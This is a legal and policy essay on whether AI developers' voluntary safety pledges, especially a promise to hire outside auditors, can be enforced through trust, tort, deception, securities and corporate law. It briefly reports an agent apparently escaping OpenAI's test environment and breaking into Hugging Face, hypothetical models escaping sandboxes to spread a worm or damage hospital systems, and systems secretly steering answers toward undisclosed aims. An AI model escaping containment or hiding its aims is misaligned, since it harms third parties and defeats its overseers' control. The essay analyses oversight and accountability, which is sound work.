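A charitable trust is an arrangement in which someone holds property for a purpose that benefits the public. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the elements in January 2026 in an *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. The person providing the property, called the settlor, must have indicated an intent to create a trust; there must be property for the trust to hold; and the purpose must be charitable. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes.

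Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. He claimed that he gave it on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broke the trust by turning it into a commercial business. (Brockman has since signed the Accord for OpenAI, and Musk has signed it for xAI.) AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever.

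When the judge refused in 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial, she wrote that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. According to Fortune (2025), Musk had no standing to challenge the restructuring without a trust, but the judge indicated that she would lean towards blocking it if one existed.

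In January 2026, the judge let the case against OpenAI go to trial. OpenAI had argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, which was traditionally the state attorney general's job. The judge disagreed, partly because of an earlier California case in which the court let a donor sue. The donor had paid the University of California, Los Angeles to create a professorship in heart and chest surgery, and the university took the money but failed to hire anyone qualified. That case is close to a dispute over a developer's failure to appoint an auditor it had promised.

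After a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury never reached the merits, so the case does not settle whether the founders' assurances created a trust or whether OpenAI breached it.

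Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes a different Ninth Circuit appeal, which xAI brought over trade secrets. The wider lawsuit also continued. On 1 July, the judge named a mediator for the antitrust claims and every claim without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

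The auditor pledge would fail as a charitable trust because the companies set aside no property. A donor who wanted an enforceable audit function could create one by giving money to a nonprofit developer specifically to pay for it, but would still have to sue before the legal deadline. Musk's deadline depended on when he discovered, or should have discovered, the harm, and he argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he couldn't see the full extent of the change until 2023. A safety institution can also weaken gradually, with a smaller budget one year and a narrower mandate the next. A donor who sues after the first cut may have too little evidence, but waiting for more may mean missing the deadline to sue. It is much easier to sue in time over a missed hiring deadline, because everyone knows when it passed.

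Under California law, making a promise without intending to keep it can also be fraud, because a promise implies an intention to perform it. Brockman had written privately in 2017 that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and the judge in the case thought a jury could read his notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. Claimants seldom have evidence like this before they sue. A company that sincerely planned to hire an auditor and later changed its mind has not committed this kind of fraud, though regulators have separate powers over deception.

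### Negligence

A person injured by an AI system may not need a pledge to sue. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that everyone already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. They owe this duty to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. In a hypothetical case from the paper, written two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide.

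In a negligence case, a pledge may be evidence of what reasonable care requires, or it may create an additional duty.

A pledge is quite useful as evidence in a negligence case. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If only five of the six companies hire auditors, an injured person can ask the sixth why it omitted a precaution that its competitors took and that it had called critical. A company's own published policy can also be evidence, although most American courts do not treat breaking an internal rule as negligence in itself.

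*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) goes further and argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. It relies on *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which tugboats without working radio receivers missed warnings of a storm that sank the barges they were towing. Most other tugs had no such radios either. The court still found the owners liable because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save, so following an industry's usual practice does not rule out negligence.

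"Legal force" overstates the standard's effect, though. A court considers the standard only after somebody has been injured, and weighs it with the other evidence, so nobody can use it beforehand to make a company hire an auditor. The tugboat case also makes pledges somewhat less important, since the court required radios even though no owner had promised them.

The second possibility is a duty that comes from the undertaking itself. Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who undertakes a service that another person needs for protection must perform it with reasonable care. A careless provider is liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk of that harm, or if the other person was harmed because they relied on the undertaking. Section 324A extends this duty to third parties. If A undertakes a service for B that A should recognise as necessary to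 protect C, C can sue on similar grounds, or on the ground that A took over a duty B already owed to C.

The auditor pledge fits these sections badly. A company that promises to have its own controls checked is not obviously providing a service to anyone else. The Restatement also leaves open whether a bare promise is enough when the company never starts to perform it. A company that never hires an auditor usually hasn't increased the risk beyond what it was before the pledge. An injured stranger who had never heard of the Accord cannot claim to have relied on it. The argument would be stronger if the company had cut its own checks because it expected an auditor who never came, or if a customer had dropped its own tests for the same reason.

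Section 324A fits the auditor better than the developer, because an auditor provides a service to someone else and should know that third parties depend on it. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court held an insurance company liable to workers injured when a construction hoist fell, because the insurer had inspected the site carelessly. An AI auditor could face similar claims, and would have a reason to insist on a narrow scope of work or a promise that the developer will cover its losses. Private law could therefore put more pressure on a careless auditor than on a developer that hired no auditor.

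### Proving that a missing institution caused the harm

Van der Merwe and colleagues list causation among the main limits of negligence law for AI. A victim of theft may never learn that the thief used an AI system, let alone which one, and several companies may have helped build and supply it.

The problem is worse when the missing precaution is an institution. Suppose that a company without an auditor lets a model escape from a test environment in 2027 and damage a hospital's computers. The hospital must show that an auditor would probably have prevented this. The auditor's brief would have had to cover test environments, the auditor would have had to examine this one before the escape and notice the gap, and the company would have had to fix it in time. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all four would have happened is

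0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

The civil standard of proof is "more likely than not", or above 0.5, so the hospital would lose even though each step was likely. If each step were 90% likely, the combined probability would be about 0.66 and the hospital would win. Juries don't multiply probabilities like this, but the hospital needs every step, and a defence lawyer can attack each one.

A missing filter is much easier to litigate. If a criminal got dangerous instructions from a model that lacked a promised filter, an expert can run the criminal's request through such a filter and see whether the filter blocks it.

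Some states relax the rule for patients. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, and the Washington Supreme Court let the case go to a jury although he would probably have died anyway. A similar rule would suit cases where a developer lacked the auditors it had pledged, but courts have mostly confined it to medicine, where survival statistics are available. No comparable figures exist for how often AI auditors prevent accidents.

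In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes letting a victim's case reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model behaved much as a human criminal would or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. This would avoid part of the difficulty, because the victim could focus on the model's behaviour and wouldn't have to work out what an auditor might have found if there had been one.

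### Do such lawsuits reward companies for promising less?

A company that publishes a detailed safety policy gives future claimants a list of things to check, so its lawyers may advise it to publish less or to replace "will" with "aim to". Ramakrishnan describes a closely related danger, that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks while society relies heavily on them to find those risks. For this reason, he calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse".

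One reply is that silence gives a company only limited protection, because the general duty of care applies even to companies that promise nothing, and a court can judge them by the practices of competitors that promised more. This is persuasive if one company stays silent while the others hire auditors, but less so if all six make their pledges vague, because the court would then have no higher practice to compare them with. A court could still follow the tugboat case and find the whole industry's practice negligent, but judges would have to be confident about a technology they understand much less well than radios.

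Kierans and colleagues also reply that good records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that evidence of sound governance can reduce liability and make insurance and financing easier to get. An AI company with a working audit team would likewise have evidence to show a jury. But the company would get this benefit from having the team, whether or not it had publicly promised one.

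Lawmakers could also provide that a promise exceeding normal practice doesn't raise the standard of care for the company that made it. For a similar reason, American courts already refuse to admit repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so that owners won't hesitate to make them. Protecting promises this way would remove the deterrent to making them, but also much of their legal value to victims. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or credibly neutral outside experts, should have the power to check developers before harm occurs.

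The objection is probably right that fear of lawsuits makes companies promise less firmly. It seems weaker as a claim about how companies behave, because the same fear gives them a reason to take the precautions.

### Soft standards in a Dutch court

Courts elsewhere have let claimants use non-binding standards before an injury happens. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued the oil company Shell over its greenhouse gas emissions on behalf of current and future Dutch residents, as Loyens & Loeff's *Case analysis* describes. The group asked the court to change Shell's future conduct.

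In 2021, the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. No statute set this target, and the court relied instead on an "unwritten standard of care" in the Dutch Civil Code. According to an article in *Retos de la transición energética*, the court interpreted that standard in light of human rights such as the right to life. It also drew on the United Nations' guiding principles for business, which do not bind companies.

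The Court of Appeal annulled the order on 12 November 2024. It agreed that oil and gas companies have a duty of care to combat dangerous climate change, as Norton Rose Fulbright reports, and it based Shell's obligation on what Mondaq translates as a "social standard of care". But it found that it could not hold Shell to any particular percentage cut in emissions. A voluntary commitment can also help the company that made it. Shell had set its own target for emissions from its operations, and the court saw no sign that it was about to miss what the law required for those emissions.

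Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that an obligation without a target is too weak to bind. The court held a hearing in May 2026, which Milieudefensie (2026) called the first time any country's top court had considered a company's civil duty to reduce emissions. The court will review how the law was applied, without taking new evidence. Insurance Journal (2026) expected a decision in early 2027, while Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) puts it in the second or third quarter.

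A court that reasoned like the Dutch appeal judges might hold that AI developers must guard against severe risks, and might cite the Accord as evidence of what responsible companies do, but refuse to require any particular measure. A request for an outside auditor might have a slightly better chance than a request for a specific percentage cut in emissions. The Dutch judges had no agreed way to calculate one company's share of a global reduction, but a court wouldn't need such a calculation to conclude that a company needs an outside check.

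### What could a court order?

Even if a claimant wins, money is a poor remedy for a missing auditor, because the loss is hard to value before an accident and may be irreparable after one. The claimant would rather have a court order the developer to provide the auditor. Courts can order someone to perform a promise, but they rarely order a business to keep running an activity.

The leading English case is *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores*, reported in 1998. Argyll ran a Safeway supermarket in a Sheffield shopping centre under a 35-year lease that required it to keep the shop open during normal trading hours. The supermarket was losing money, and Argyll closed it in 1995 with many years of the lease left. The landlord wanted it reopened because a large supermarket brings customers to the smaller shops. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to order this and left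 the landlord to claim damages.

Lord Hoffmann gave several reasons for not ordering Argyll to keep the shop open. The parties might return to court repeatedly to argue over whether Argyll was running it properly, and the court could enforce the order only by punishing Argyll for contempt, which is a harsh way to manage a business. The lease did not define how the shop should operate. An order could also cost Argyll far more than the landlord would gain. He distinguished an order to carry on an activity from an order to achieve a result, such as completing a building, where the judge can inspect the finished work once.

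By that test, the December pledge is easier to enforce than the September one. "Sign a contract with an outside auditor" describes a result, which a judge can check quickly. "Work with an independent auditor" and "empower an internal team" describe continuing activities, and a judge would face repeated disputes about access, budgets and whether managers listened. A court would therefore be most willing to order a company to sign the contract, which is also the commitment that a company can most easily satisfy in form only.

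American courts are also reluctant to order performance that would be too burdensome to supervise. They have supervised prisons and school systems for years, but usually to enforce constitutional rights. A judge is unlikely to take on the same work to enforce a one-page accord between companies.

### When a public declaration was enough

International law can hold a state to a public promise even if no other state accepted it or gave anything in exchange, which contract law generally doesn't do. In the early 1970s, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. During the case, the French president and his ministers announced publicly that France would finish its 1974 tests and then move underground. In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the court held that these statements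 bound France. People with authority to commit France had made them publicly and, in the court's view, with an intention to be bound, so good faith required France to keep its word.

The auditor pledge would meet most of these conditions if companies were states. Executives with authority made it in public, and others have reason to rely on it. It is again uncertain whether the companies intended to be bound. In a 1986 border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, judges of the same court declined to treat a press statement by Mali's president as binding, partly because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement instead. The same reasoning could apply to the pledge, since the six companies have large legal departments and could also have made an agreement.

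Even France's binding declaration gave the other side less than it wanted. The court found that the dispute had disappeared, so it closed the case without ordering anything. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case and failed, because the 1974 judgment concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

### Writing the pledge as a contract

A developer that wants its promise to bind can avoid most of these problems by drafting it as a contract. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a contract in which an AI company would agree in advance to give away a share of its profits if they ever became enormous, measured against world economic output. The promise would cost the company little to make while such profits were unlikely, and the contract would make it harder to back out once the company had them.

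An auditor clause could use the same approach. Each company would sign a contract with a named counterparty, such as an independent foundation, which would give something in return and have an express right to sue. The contract would define what makes an auditor independent, list what the auditor may examine, and state what the company owes if it has no auditor. The foundation would not have to prove that it relied on the company's promise or that an auditor would have changed the outcome of an accident.

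A drafter would need to set the sum owed carefully, because American courts enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a penalty, and nobody knows how large the loss from a month without an auditor would be. A drafter might instead let the company choose each month between having an auditor and paying the foundation. But a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could then pay indefinitely and never have an auditor, without breaking its promise.

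## Can regulators and investors treat a broken pledge as deception?

A company that breaks a pledge may have misled the people who heard it, and American law treats that as a separate wrong. Whoever brings such a case has to show that the company led people to believe something untrue, but not that the pledge was a contract or that a missing auditor caused an accident. Consumer protection authorities can make this claim on behalf of customers, and shareholders can make a similar one if they lost money.

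### Deception under section 5

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC set out three elements of deception. The company must have made a representation or left out something it should have disclosed. That representation or omission must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect whether they buy a product or how they use it. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

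After seven companies made their commitments at the White House in July 2023, advocacy groups and some members of Congress asked for enforceable rules. The law firm Kelley Drye's commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* (2023) argued that the FTC could already enforce the commitments "for what they are", because senior officials of each company had affirmed them in public and some companies had repeated them on their websites. A company that then broke its commitments would have misled consumers.

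The main precedents concern voluntary privacy schemes. Under the EU-US Safe Harbor, American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they publicly certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. No company had to join, but the FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply, and did the same under the scheme's successor, Privacy Shield. It has also challenged companies that falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own voluntary codes.

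Kelley Drye adds that the FTC considers the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful drafting may not protect a company. Crowell & Moring's *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance?* (2024) summarises FTC guidance that an AI company's privacy commitments count even if it made them in promotional material or elsewhere online.

One weakness is that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, as Kelley Drye admits. Companies often settle to avoid the cost of litigation, so judges have rarely decided how broadly the theory applies.

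### Does it work for promises to build institutions?

The FTC would first have to show that the company itself made the representation. This is easy for the Accord's September text, which executives signed, but harder for the 31 December deadline, because the public knows of it from the White House and reporters. A company would remove this difficulty by repeating the date on its own website.

A company might also argue that it was speaking to the president about public policy, and that the First Amendment protects such speech more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument when Marc Kasky sued it over statements he said were false. Nike had made them in press releases and letters to universities, in response to critics who accused its Asian suppliers of running sweatshops. In 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled that the statements were commercial speech, partly because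 Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the issue. A developer describing its own audit arrangements is in much the same position as Nike.

The Safe Harbor cases don't fit the auditor pledge very well, because they mostly concerned claims about the present. Typically, a company's website still presented its certification as current after it had lapsed. A promise to hire an auditor is about the future, so it can't be false in the same way on the day the company makes it. A company that sincerely planned to hire an auditor and then failed to could argue that it had misled nobody.

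The FTC has brought many cases over broken promises, such as a promise never to share customers' data. Those customers kept handing over data while the promise stood, so the company was continuing to mislead them. If a company pledged to have an auditor in place by a deadline and left the pledge on its website uncorrected after that date, the FTC could make a similar argument, because readers would reasonably assume that the auditor was in place.

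Vague wording is a smaller obstacle to a deception claim than to a contract claim. Kelley Drye acknowledges that verbs like "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the 2023 signatories leeway, but says the FTC could immediately enforce their promises to test models and report their limitations. "Will aim to hire an external auditor by 31 December" falls between these two kinds of wording. A contract lawyer would see only a duty to try, but an ordinary consumer would probably expect an auditor by January. "Empower a team" would be much harder for the FTC to enforce, because no particular fact would make it false.

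Materiality is probably the biggest problem for a deception claim about the board committee. Few people choose a chatbot because a committee of the developer's directors receives reports on its controls. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, but the company can offer evidence that its customers didn't care. An external auditor is more likely to influence a purchase, particularly by a hospital or bank that can't inspect a model itself. Both sides would presumably commission surveys of business customers, which could settle the question.

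Even a strong case depends on the FTC choosing to bring it, because federal courts have held since the 1970s that neither consumers nor competitors can sue under the FTC Act. The sanction for a first deception is also usually mild. The FTC obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that requires the company to stop, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

The law firm Kelley Drye calls states' powers over deception "virtually identical" to the FTC's, but state attorneys general can often seek penalties sooner, for a first violation. Many state laws also let consumers sue, although they usually have to show a loss. A subscriber would have trouble proving that a chatbot was worth less than they paid because it had no auditor.

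### What the authorities did in 2026

In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a republished article from the technology newsletter Platformer. The state's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company and Altman of concealing serious risks, suppressing internal warnings and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Alleged deception about the product is central to the case, but the announcement does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise to build or maintain a safety institution.

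On 3 August, after the Hugging Face breach, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Altman that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws. They objected that OpenAI had tested a hacking agent without confirming that the test environment was sealed, and had not noticed the agent's escape until Hugging Face detected the intrusion. They did not cite a broken pledge, but they told OpenAI to preserve its records on oversight of model evaluations and on any concerns about additional safeguards. Those records could later help someone compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct.

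The FTC is investigating several developers. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency opened the inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) points out that the confirmation came one day after the Accord was signed. A breach of the Accord cannot have prompted the inquiry, because the inquiry opened before the signing. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) describes its subject as possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers.

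In October, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials and content about privacy policies. The investigation doesn't yet include a claim that either company broke a pledge, but an investigator would need marketing materials and records of safeguards to make that claim.

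The present Commission is willing to infer promises that companies never wrote down. On 1 July, it proposed a policy statement on AI systems that steer their answers towards undisclosed aims, such as ideological ones. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog from the law firm Covington, the FTC reasons that developers have represented, partly by implication, that their systems aim to be accurate and objective, so a company that secretly designs its system to pursue something else may be deceiving its users. If a general sales pitch can imply a promise of objectivity, a signed statement that an independent auditor will check a company's controls should be an easier case. However, the proposal also treats some state AI laws as a cause of deception, so the Commission is not simply trying to be stricter with developers.

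Eight states then sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. All allege that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a safe product although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for different ages. The states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Arizona also argues that OpenAI has moved away from its original public-interest mission. This claim comes closest to a complaint about how the company organises itself, but departing from a mission is much vaguer than failing to create a named body.

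These suits could become expensive. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that they follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

On 17 November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency. The law firm Crowell & Moring say it will lead enforcement of the state's new law on frontier AI and lend technical expertise to other investigations. The announcement did not include a lawsuit, so it too involves no claim about a pledge. The unit could matter later, because judging whether an auditor had meaningful access to a model requires people who understand models.

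Kelley Drye wrote in 2023 that the FTC "can find ways to enforce" the commitments "and probably will". None of these actions has borne out that prediction. The authorities have pursued harm to children, false assurances about a product and careless testing, which are easier to explain to a jury than an unfilled post. They can also act without a pledge under the ban on unfair practices, which covers conduct that causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the conduct's benefits don't outweigh. The argument that a broken pledge is deception may well be right, but an agency with limited staff has little reason to start with it.

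### When can investors sue?

The main American rule on securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under a 1934 statute. Investors must show that the company made a false or misleading statement of a material fact, that it knew this or was extremely reckless about it, that they relied on the statement when trading, and that they lost money because it was false. They don't have to prove that they read the statement if the shares trade on an efficient market, because courts then presume that the price reflected the statement and that investors relied on the price.

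Companies often defend themselves by calling a statement puffery, meaning it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "We are committed to the highest standards of safety" is probably puffery, but a specific claim such as "An outside firm tested our controls in March" is not.

The insurer Cigna won with this defence in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna had bought a company that ran health plans under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. In 2016, the government barred Cigna from enrolling new members in these plans because of serious compliance failures, and its share price fell. Investors pointed to annual reports in which Cigna said it had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules, and to a code of ethics that stressed integrity. The federal appeals court in New York held that these statements were too generic for investors to sue over. The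 annual reports also warned how complicated the rules were, which made Cigna's remarks in them sound cautious.

In two 2012 decisions, however, judges let investors pursue at least some of their claims after fatal accidents. BP had told investors that it was introducing a company-wide system for managing operational safety. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, investors alleged that the system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas dismissed many of the claims but allowed some about the safety programme. Massey Energy had praised its safety programmes and published an injury rate better than the industry's average. After an explosion killed 29 miners at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, investors alleged that the rate was false and that the company was accumulating serious violations. A judge in that state let the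 case proceed, and Massey's new owner later settled for $265 million.

The BP and Massey decisions were early rulings on what the investors had alleged, and neither court found that the company had committed fraud. But they suggest that a company gets less protection when it describes a safety programme in enough detail for someone to check it. Cigna said only that it had procedures, while BP described what its system would do and Massey gave a number.

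The BP investors also had trouble with damages. Many said they would not have bought the shares if they had known how risky BP's operations were. In 2015, a federal appeals court refused to let investors who bought before the explosion sue together on this theory, because some of them might have bought anyway. AI investors could face the same problem, since people who buy shares in a frontier developer know the business is risky.

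### Developers with public shareholders

Most of the Accord's signatories could now face this kind of lawsuit. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia have had public shareholders for years. SpaceX, which appears in place of xAI on the White House's December list, went public in June. Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*.

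OpenAI is the exception. It said in June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026), but it still had no listing date on 5 December (NTV, *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat*, 2026). It could list as early as 2027. Rule 10b-5 already applies when OpenAI sells shares privately, though those buyers can't rely on the presumption about market prices.

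An initial public offering carries stricter liability. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement for their shares, which the company files before selling them, contained a material falsehood. They don't have to prove that the company knew it was false. Initial public offerings are also excluded from a protection that Congress created in 1995 for companies' statements about their plans. That protection otherwise applies if the statements come with meaningful warnings or if investors can't prove that the company knew they were false.

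Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* quotes its warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". An investor who read this could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as Anthropic standing by its September pledge of embedded evaluators, while the rest of its programme for pacing AI development depends on the whole industry. The pledge about evaluators is the most important to follow because outsiders could eventually find out whether the evaluators arrived.

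Warning investors about a risk does not protect a company that knows the risk has already materialised. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet, which had warned that privacy failures could harm its business when, they alleged, it already knew of one in its social network, Google+. If an AI developer's auditor reports in March that its controls are failing, and the developer tells investors in April that they "may" prove inadequate, the audit report would be the investors' best evidence that the developer knew of the failure. Shareholder lawsuits therefore give developers a reason to correct their public statements after a bad audit, but also a reason not to commission a thorough one.

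### The auditor pledge

Suppose one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January 2027 and says so. Investors would struggle to sue, because the pledge was a statement about a plan and they would need evidence that the company never meant to carry it out. Anthropic's investors could not use the stricter rules for offerings to sue over the December deadline, because the company listed two weeks before the White House announced that deadline. Investors might also have no loss to prove, since the share price may not fall, and could even rise if they expected the company to release models faster. The FTC would have a somewhat better case because it need not prove intent or loss, but the company's announcement would correct the false impression from then on.

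The position changes if the company says nothing and keeps advertising its participation in the Accord. Customers would probably infer that it had an auditor, and the FTC could bring a case much like the ones it brought over lapsed Safe Harbor certifications. Investors would still need to show that the auditor mattered to the share price, which they might only be able to do after an accident.

Suppose the company hires an auditor on time and announces that independent experts are checking its controls, but gives the auditor only a slide presentation to examine. It has met the deadline but made a false statement about the present, which is a much stronger case for deception than a missed date. In 2014, the FTC took action against TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe said it rechecked every site each year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped the check more than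 1,000 times. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

The SEC has also treated sham audits as a matter for investors. After a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the SEC accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates for its dams. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023. The SEC does not have to prove that investors relied on a false statement or lost money, so it could act against a listed developer even when shareholders could not.

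A developer would therefore run a greater legal risk by announcing a sham auditor than by admitting that it had none. That seems right as a rule about honesty, but it does little to get auditors hired, because a company can also avoid liability for deception by no longer claiming to have an auditor, which is cheaper than hiring a real one.

Deception law can still lead to a mandatory audit after an alleged deception. In 2002, the FTC alleged that Microsoft had falsely claimed to protect its Passport login service with reasonable security measures, although the agency knew of no breach. In the settlement, Microsoft agreed to maintain a security programme and have an independent professional certify it every two years for 20 years. A developer that misled the public about its auditor could face a similar order, which would legally require the audit it had pledged.

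## Can a company bind itself through its charter and board?

A developer can make a safety institution hard to remove, without a regulator's order, by writing it into its charter or bylaws. A corporation files its charter with a state, and its bylaws govern how the board and shareholders' meetings work. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Delaware charters, so Delaware law largely determines who can change those charters and who can sue over them.

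If a company announces an oversight team in a blog post, its managers can disband the team the next day. A board committee is a little safer because only the directors can abolish it, though a simple majority of them can usually do so at a single meeting. To change the charter, the directors have to propose an amendment and the holders of most of the voting shares have to approve it. The charter can also require a larger majority or the consent of a particular shareholder.

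| Where the company creates the body | Who can abolish it | Who can sue if the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post or company policy | Managers | Nobody, unless they have a claim such as deception or reliance |
| Board resolution | A majority of the directors | Shareholders, if the directors acted in bad faith |
| Charter | The directors and most of the voting shares, or more if the charter requires it | Shareholders |
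| Agreement with an attorney general | The company and the attorney general together | The attorney general |

A charter protects an institution only from people who lack the votes to amend it. Founders who hold most of the votes can write an audit team into the charter this year and delete it next year. For the commitment to last, someone whose interests differ from the founders' needs a say. At OpenAI, that role belongs to a nonprofit that two state attorneys general supervise, and at Anthropic it belongs to a trust. The Accord does not require such a body, and a signatory could keep all four of the Accord's promises without changing its charter.

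### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* describes such a corporation as a for-profit company without the usual legal obligation to put enriching investors first. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter.

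The people this duty is meant to benefit cannot enforce it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce it. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of its shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

For companies as large as these developers, the $2 million alternative to a 2% stake, available only if the company is listed, matters a great deal. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion after its first day of trading, so a 2% stake would cost $40 billion, while an investor with $2 million owns about a millionth of the company. OpenAI is still unlisted, and when it restructured in October 2025, 2% of its business was worth roughly $10 billion, which only a few large investors could have reached on their own.

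Even a shareholder who qualifies to sue will probably lose. Directors have met their duty if their decision was informed, they had no personal stake in it, and some person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that weighed safety against revenue and chose revenue would normally pass this test. Public benefit corporation status therefore allows directors to put safety first but rarely gives anyone the power to require it.

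### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI has much stronger duties than this because it began as a charity. Attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so officials in both states could challenge a plan that stripped the nonprofit of its assets or purpose. In 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general objected, it kept the nonprofit in control. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state rarely intervenes at this level, and usually does so in cases involving nonprofit hospitals.

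OpenAI made its commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same terms, which were Delaware's conditions for not objecting to the recapitalization.

The most important terms concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors on the nonprofit's board who oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require protective measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it can act on dangers the company's safety framework missed. OpenAI also had to sign a contract between the nonprofit and the business that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions,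 and to send a copy to the California attorney general.

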